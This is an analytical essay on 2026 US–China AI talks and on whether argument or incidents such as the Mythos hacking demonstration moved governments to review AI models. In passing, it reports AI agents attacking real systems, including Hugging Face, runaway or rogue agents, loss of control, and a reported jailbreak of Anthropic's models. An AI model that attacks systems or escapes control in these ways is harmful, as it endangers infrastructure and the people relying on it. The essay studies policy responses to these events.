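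A few days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue", with an exchange "in November 2026".

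The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing evidently kept saying "AI". The two terms can still refer to the same subject, because Trump uses his for AI in general, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. But if two governments describe a three-sentence agreement differently, they may well disagree about terms that are harder to define, such as "incident".

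Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the American announcement does not define that word. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to state television, gives the fullest Chinese agenda. A person involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The article suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to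 have a voice, which conflicts with the American position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had written that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by early December.

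The Shenzhen meeting did produce one reported result. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xi may not have had to change his position to accept it. He had already said in September that AI should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

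### Arguing in the middle of a trade negotiation

The dialogue's format suits persuasion well, because few people take part, they meet in private, and the stated purpose is to exchange views. The disadvantage is that it is part of the trade consultations. The same officials are also exchanging tariff cuts and farm purchases, and they could easily treat a claim about AI as one more thing to trade.

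The dispute over chips makes this worse. On 12 November a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Four days later the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the presidents' meeting left the dispute unresolved. Bessent probably could not have conceded much anyway. He said afterwards that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions" on chips.

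Some Americans also value the talks as a way to gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking lets the United States see where China is going with AI. Without talks, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese delegate who reads that has a good reason to admit nothing, whereas Checkel's case for private talks depends on participants being willing to admit doubts.

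The incident channel has the same problem, since a government that reports a runaway model also reveals that its safeguards failed. Even so, the channel might do more for persuasion than the talks. 玉渊谭天 argues that without reported cases, nobody can learn how the risks develop. If both governments had the same list of incidents, they could at least argue from common facts. The American proposal before the September summit covered only incidents that threaten national security, so each government would decide which failures the other heard about.

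Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whom would officials believe?

Independent scientists have the strongest claim to be disinterested. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of a technology he had helped to create. Like the retired brigadier who doubted the value of landmines, he was criticising work that had made his name. But an official who doesn't want to believe him can cite Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks fears of human extinction are greatly exaggerated.

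Company heads have better access to governments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI and several other executives attended the White House dinner for Xi. Their warnings are hard to interpret, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. Their actions can be more informative. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Altman also slowed OpenAI's work.

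Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI companies are moving recklessly fast. She believes the head of a company would issue a public warning 60 per cent of the time if this were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. Slowing down costs money, so she thinks he would slow down only 20 per cent of the time if it were true and 4 per cent if it were false.

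> After a warning: 0.1 / 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17, so her belief rises to about 14 per cent
>
> After a slowdown: 0.1 / 0.9 × 5 ≈ 0.56, so her belief rises to about 36 per cent

An official in Beijing might use very different numbers. Amodei's announcement also said that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", which the official could read as a call to slow China down too.

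An official can also believe a warning and decide that someone else should act on it. 信報 reported that, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. In November he was still saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have no product to sell, but their nationality still matters. In September 2025 its American counterpart found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and the commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese official would have expected an American agency to publish such findings anyway, so they gave her little reason to change her mind.

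Religious leaders also have nothing to sell, but they can't claim to know whether a safeguard works. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because AI, like the industrial revolution in the time of Leo XIII, raised new questions about human dignity and labour. He can speak with authority about which decisions people should never hand over to a machine. He is American, and several senior officials in Washington, including Vance, are Catholic. He has much less standing in Beijing, because the Communist Party forbids its members to practise a religion and the Holy See has no diplomatic relations with China.

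Checkel's third condition is that the speaker belong to the listener's group. Trump administration officials probably see security professionals and the founders of American companies as part of their group more readily than scientists who work through the UN. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and an official who shares that view may stop listening as soon as an argument sounds international. An argument for caution might be more persuasive from someone with a long record of wanting America to win the AI race.

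The obvious insider in Beijing is Yao. He taught at Princeton, moved to Tsinghua University in 2004, later gave up his American citizenship, and received a personal letter from Xi in 2024. He has also signed statements with Hinton and Bengio about the danger of losing control of AI. Hardly anyone else has such standing in both capitals, so an argument would probably have to pass from a Western scientist to a Chinese one and then to an official.

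This account of Beijing relies on careers and honours, which show whom the leadership respects but not whose advice it takes. There seems to be no survey of Chinese officials like the one Tkeshelashvili and colleagues carried out in the United States.

### The forums compared

In this table, "no evidence" means that there is too little on the public record to judge.

| Forum | Size and privacy | Mandate | Who speaks | Can participants change position? |
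|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Large and mostly public, with some closed sessions | To adopt a text that officials wrote beforehand | Leaders, company heads, scientists | Hardly at all on the text; no evidence about the closed sessions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Up to 193 states, much of it public | To discuss, not to negotiate | Government delegates and invited experts | No evidence |
| Safety Report and UN panel | Experts draft in private and publish the results | To assess evidence without recommending policy | Scientists, without full American support | The experts can; no evidence on the officials who read them |
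| Network of government institutes | Small and technical, without China | To compare ways of testing models | Government testers | Probably on methods; they don't decide policy |
| Unofficial scientific meetings | Small and private | To find common ground | Eminent Chinese and Western scientists | Yes, but most already agree; no evidence of an effect on officials |
| US–China dialogue | Small and private | To exchange views, alongside trade talks | Bessent and He | Not on chips, for Bessent; no evidence on other subjects or on He |

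## Have governments changed their minds about AI risk, and did argument do it?

In February 2025, JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, just after his government had scrapped the previous administration's rules on testing AI models. In April 2026 he told the heads of the largest AI companies that their new models could help hackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. By June President Trump had signed an order on checking such models before release. Britain changed its position on the International Criminal Court only after an election, but Trump and Vance had been in office throughout, which makes persuasion more plausible in their case. However, Anthropic had also just shown what its Mythos model could do, so that demonstration, rather than argument, may have changed their minds.

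Britain's government changed its view in 2023, before any AI system had done anything so alarming. Its case therefore gives a clearer idea of what argument can do without such events.

### Britain before the incidents

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and stressed innovation. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. To support this, he quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

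Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". In June he put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently warned against a race to "God-like AI", in charge of a £100 million taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute.

This looks a good deal like persuasion. Sunak's position and his reasons changed soon after he heard the argument, and he took his new reason from the people who had made it. ChatGPT, released the previous November, had made AI hard to ignore, but somebody still had to argue that AI could end humanity, because a chatbot that writes essays doesn't make that obvious. Sunak also had an interest in believing the argument, since he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. And he gave up little by believing it. He held a summit and funded an institute, but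 said he would not rush to regulate.

Labour won the 2024 election and promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute kept testing models and is the part of Sunak's policy that has lasted best.

There is little evidence from 2026. On 15 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech in New York, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. A group that coordinates the resilience of British finance was also arranging an emergency briefing for chief executives. The institute's tests may have influenced Bailey, but he may have been following American officials, who had called in their own bankers eight days earlier.

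### From deregulation to review

American policy changed later and went further. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, where companies need the government's consent in practice although no law requires it.

| Date | Position or measure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's order on safety testing | To remove barriers to American leadership |
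| February 2025 | Vance attacks AI regulation in Paris | Too many rules could kill a new industry |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan promises to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" | America is racing for dominance, mainly against China |
| April 2026 | Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warn companies and banks about new models | Hackers could use them against banks and infrastructure |
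| 21 May 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of an order on reviewing models | It might cost America its lead |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a version that invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before release | To find and repair flaws in time |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models until 1 July | National security |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | National security |
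| September 2026 | The United States agrees to a dialogue with China; Trump issues another order alongside an industry accord | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI and handle incidents |

The June order lets the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to be covered, and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls made that assurance worthless, because when the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company had already seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The administration finished the details in August but had not published them by mid-October,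 so outsiders don't know which models the system covers.

The word "voluntary" doesn't show that officials were half-hearted. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without using an existing statute or asking Congress for a new one. The later restrictions put the administration's own goals at risk. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A government that talks constantly about beating China probably wouldn't take its own country's best models off the market unless it thought something serious was at stake, though that need not be safety.

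The administration's goal stayed the same. The June order opens with the claim that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to "stifle" innovation. Later that month, Bessent said he was looking for a balance between innovation and safety that would maintain the lead over China. But the administration's policy preference changed because some officials came to believe that an unchecked release could let hackers attack American banks.

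The change was also narrow. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in the spring Trump officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop state AI safety bills. In late September Vance again said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes one exception, a 6 June memorandum that required rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies. Nobody could have forced the administration to test its own systems. But the same memorandum let it drop suppliers who tried to restrict how it used their products, as Anthropic had.

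The evidence for persuasion is therefore mixed on the checklist's first question, but it is better on the sixth. The race with China gave the administration an excuse its supporters would have accepted, and Trump used it in May. The administration's own statements also didn't force it into the policy, because they committed it to the opposite one.

### Who convinced whom in Washington

Insiders have described parts of this process, mostly to journalists and anonymously. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent took a larger role after financial institutions warned him that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems open to attack. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, and private alternatives can't handle all of that. On 7 April, Bessent and Fed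 chairman Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the big banks to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

Bessent then had some success with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had not usually dealt with AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says she was receptive to his concerns about the financial sector and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court. On 17 April they both met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. According to a Trump adviser cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Wiles was supposed to listen to Amodei, work out how much was nonsense and begin looking for a solution. A sceptical listener treats an argument from an interested party in much this way, but nobody has said which of Amodei's claims she accepted.

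Vance's concern came partly from a White House briefing, according to Sarkariforms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent questioned company heads about hacking a week before Anthropic released Mythos. This was probably the call that followed the briefing. If so, Vance acted on what somebody told him AI could do, before the public had seen it and before anyone had used Mythos in an attack.

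Bessent gave similar reasons in private and in public. Officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) said he was privately alarmed that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Bessent also had something to gain from the alarm, since the June order gave the Treasury control of a new clearinghouse for software flaws. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Johnston's Chinese diplomats raise the same question about motive, because their department grew as they came to believe in cooperative security.

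The clearest account of one person changing Trump's mind concerns an argument against review. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with company executives present. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had supported the work on it but then phoned him. According to a senior official quoted by Politico and relayed by the Daily Beast, Sacks told him, "I think you're making a mistake." Trump cancelled the signing. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reports that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

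Sacks's call is a good test for bias in deciding what counts as persuasion. Sacks, a venture capitalist, passed on the technology industry's concerns, just as the bankers who warned Bessent passed on the concerns of banks. Both gave officials reasons connected to something the officials already cared about. A preference for safety rules is not enough to justify calling the bankers' warning persuasion and Sacks's call lobbying.

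Twelve days later Trump signed after all, without a ceremony. The main change, according to Lawfare, was that the period for reviewing a model shrank from 90 days to 30. That looks like a compromise between two camps. Trump made the final decision, and no insider seems to have explained why he changed his mind.

Staff changes also explain some of the shift. Sacks had given up his daily role earlier in the year, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, so influence passed to Bessent, Wiles and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Wiles and Bessent may never have shared Sacks's views. But Lutnick had complained in June 2025 that officials used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". A year later he signed the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic on national security grounds. Either he had changed his mind or he had never cared much about the principle.

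### Other causes of the American shift

The demonstration of hacking ability fits the timing better than any other rival explanation. Officials had ignored or ridiculed warnings for more than a year, then held emergency meetings within days of Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) treats the demonstration as the main cause, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities by early May.

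Incidents of AI agents attacking real systems can't explain the June order, although Klare lists rogue behaviour among the reasons for the administration's rethink. The Medicare breach in Australia became public only in September, and the attacks during the British institute's test happened in July. Earlier examples from laboratory tests could have contributed to the order. The later incidents are a much better explanation for the September measures. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) says that by then senior officials had spent months meeting almost daily to discuss guardrails.

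Public anger about AI was growing too, but mostly over issues other than frontier risk. In Lordstown, Ohio, a developer offered 120 permanent jobs at a proposed data centre, and the council's president doubted that this was enough to justify the effect on the community, according to Fortune (2025). Testing a model's hacking skills doesn't address objections like these. The backlash may still have made it politically easier for governments to displease AI companies.

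Companies lobbied on both sides. Sacks and several technology leaders helped to stop the first version of the order. Anthropic wanted federal rules and gave money to a political group that backs candidates who support such rules. Other laboratories cooperated with the government partly to avoid harsher measures. Lobbying therefore explains the June order's weaker terms better than it explains why the order was issued.

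The government also wanted the technology for itself. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and the White House was drafting guidance to let other agencies work around the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. When the company proposed expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120, the White House objected on security grounds and also worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government. A wish to use new models before others would explain early access to them, even if nobody had persuaded the government that they were dangerous.

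The export controls may also have been motivated by dislike of Anthropic. They followed a report from Amazon, which had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report described a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the administration feared the models or disliked the company. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's first priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

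Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and it allowed Anthropic's models back after less than three weeks. Concern about hacking fits both decisions better than hostility to Anthropic, which doesn't explain them. Officials may well have sincerely feared what the models could do and also been glad to discipline a company that had defied the Pentagon.

### Did earlier warnings prepare officials?

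Scientists and laboratories had been warning about dangerous AI for years. The best argument that their warnings mattered starts with the disagreement among American officials about how to respond to the same model, Mythos. Bessent wanted urgent action. Sacks said on a podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but that he didn't think it was one as long as everyone used AI to strengthen their defences. The demonstration showed that a model could find and exploit software flaws, but it took further argument to conclude that the government should examine such models before release.

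The remedy also came from people who had taken the earlier warnings seriously. Biden's order had asked companies to test their models and share the results. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May, was Biden's AI Safety Institute, renamed. Officials were considering a review like one being developed in Britain, according to the New York Times report that Platformer quotes. They needed a plan quickly, and one already existed, along with staff who knew how to carry it out.

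Warnings can also persuade people some time after they are given. Suppose that in 2025 an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the laboratories are right about how fast dangerous abilities will arrive. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing a model like Mythos by 2026 if they are right, and a 10 per cent chance if they are wrong. When the model appears, she should raise her estimate that the laboratories are right to 24 per cent.

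> 0.05 / 0.95 × 6 ≈ 0.32, so her belief rises to about 24 per cent

The warning hardly affected her when she first heard it, but it gave her a prediction to check. Without the warning, an official would see only impressive software. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, made another checkable prediction in April. He said that other companies would have similar systems in a few months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow a year to a year and a half later (Fortune, 2026). The first part came true within weeks, which gave officials some reason to take the second part seriously.

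A sceptic can answer that much the same people gave much the same warnings in 2025 and achieved nothing, and that Mythos was the new factor. The officials who reacted were those with something to lose, above all a Treasury secretary responsible for a payment system that banks had worried about for years. He didn't need a theory of AI risk to see that hackers with better tools were bad for banks. The government could also have acted without Biden's institute, because on 12 June the administration used export controls, which no AI safety campaigner had designed for this purpose.

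The policy also did not address much of what many of the scientists had warned about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear that people will lose control of AI, but the June measures deal mainly with hacking and software flaws. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that in mid-September Trump was still dismissing warnings of human extinction as a "hoax", while his administration was divided over whether to rein in AI.

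The sceptic is probably right about April, since any government would have called its bankers after learning of such a model. The case that the earlier warnings mattered is stronger for the form of the June order, because the president was open to Sacks's alternative of using AI for defence and leaving releases alone. The strength of that case depends largely on the briefing that alarmed Vance. Argument had a direct part in changing his mind if the briefing drew on the laboratories' forecasts or the British institute's work, but a much smaller part if it simply listed the systems Mythos had broken into. No published account describes the briefing in enough detail to tell.

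### China, and the agreement to talk

China's stated position has changed less than America's.

| Date | What China said or did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Economic growth and national strength |
| August 2023 | Required security assessments for many public chatbots before launch | National security and the public interest, including control of political content |
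| October 2023 | Proposed global principles under which AI would always remain under human control | AI brings unpredictable risks, and every country has a right to develop it |
| 2024 | Treated runaway AI as almost theoretical in talks with the United States | Export controls were the real problem |
| September 2026 | Agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel | AI should be "always under human control" |

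Xi's September 2026 phrase is nearly the same as the one in the 2023 principles. By the test of whether reasons change along with positions, there is no sign of persuasion. But Chinese officials have changed what they will discuss. They dismissed loss of control in 2024, but a social media account linked to state television included it in the agenda it set out for the new dialogue.

The summer's incidents could have caused that, and so could arguments from Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao or advisers such as Xue Lan. Beijing also wants relief from chip controls and likes to appear as America's equal, and a dialogue serves both aims whatever Beijing believes about AI. There seem to be no Chinese leaks like those from the White House, and so no way to tell which explanation is right. If China used the channel to report an embarrassing failure in one of its own laboratories and asked for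 nothing in return, that would suggest it was concerned about AI risk.

The American and Chinese governments were already considering talks in early May, before the Beijing summit and the summer's incidents. So Mythos may have started the process, and the incidents may have made it more urgent. Bessent was again the central figure and, according to Berkowitz, concentrated on the incident channel in the meetings before Xi's visit to Washington.

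Trump approved the dialogue about ten days after the report that he was calling the extinction warnings a hoax. Unless he privately changed his mind in that time, those warnings didn't persuade him to approve it. He may have accepted Bessent's narrower case about hackers and accidents, or he may have wanted something to announce with Xi. The two men had tariffs and farm purchases to settle the same week, and agreeing to talk about AI required little of either.
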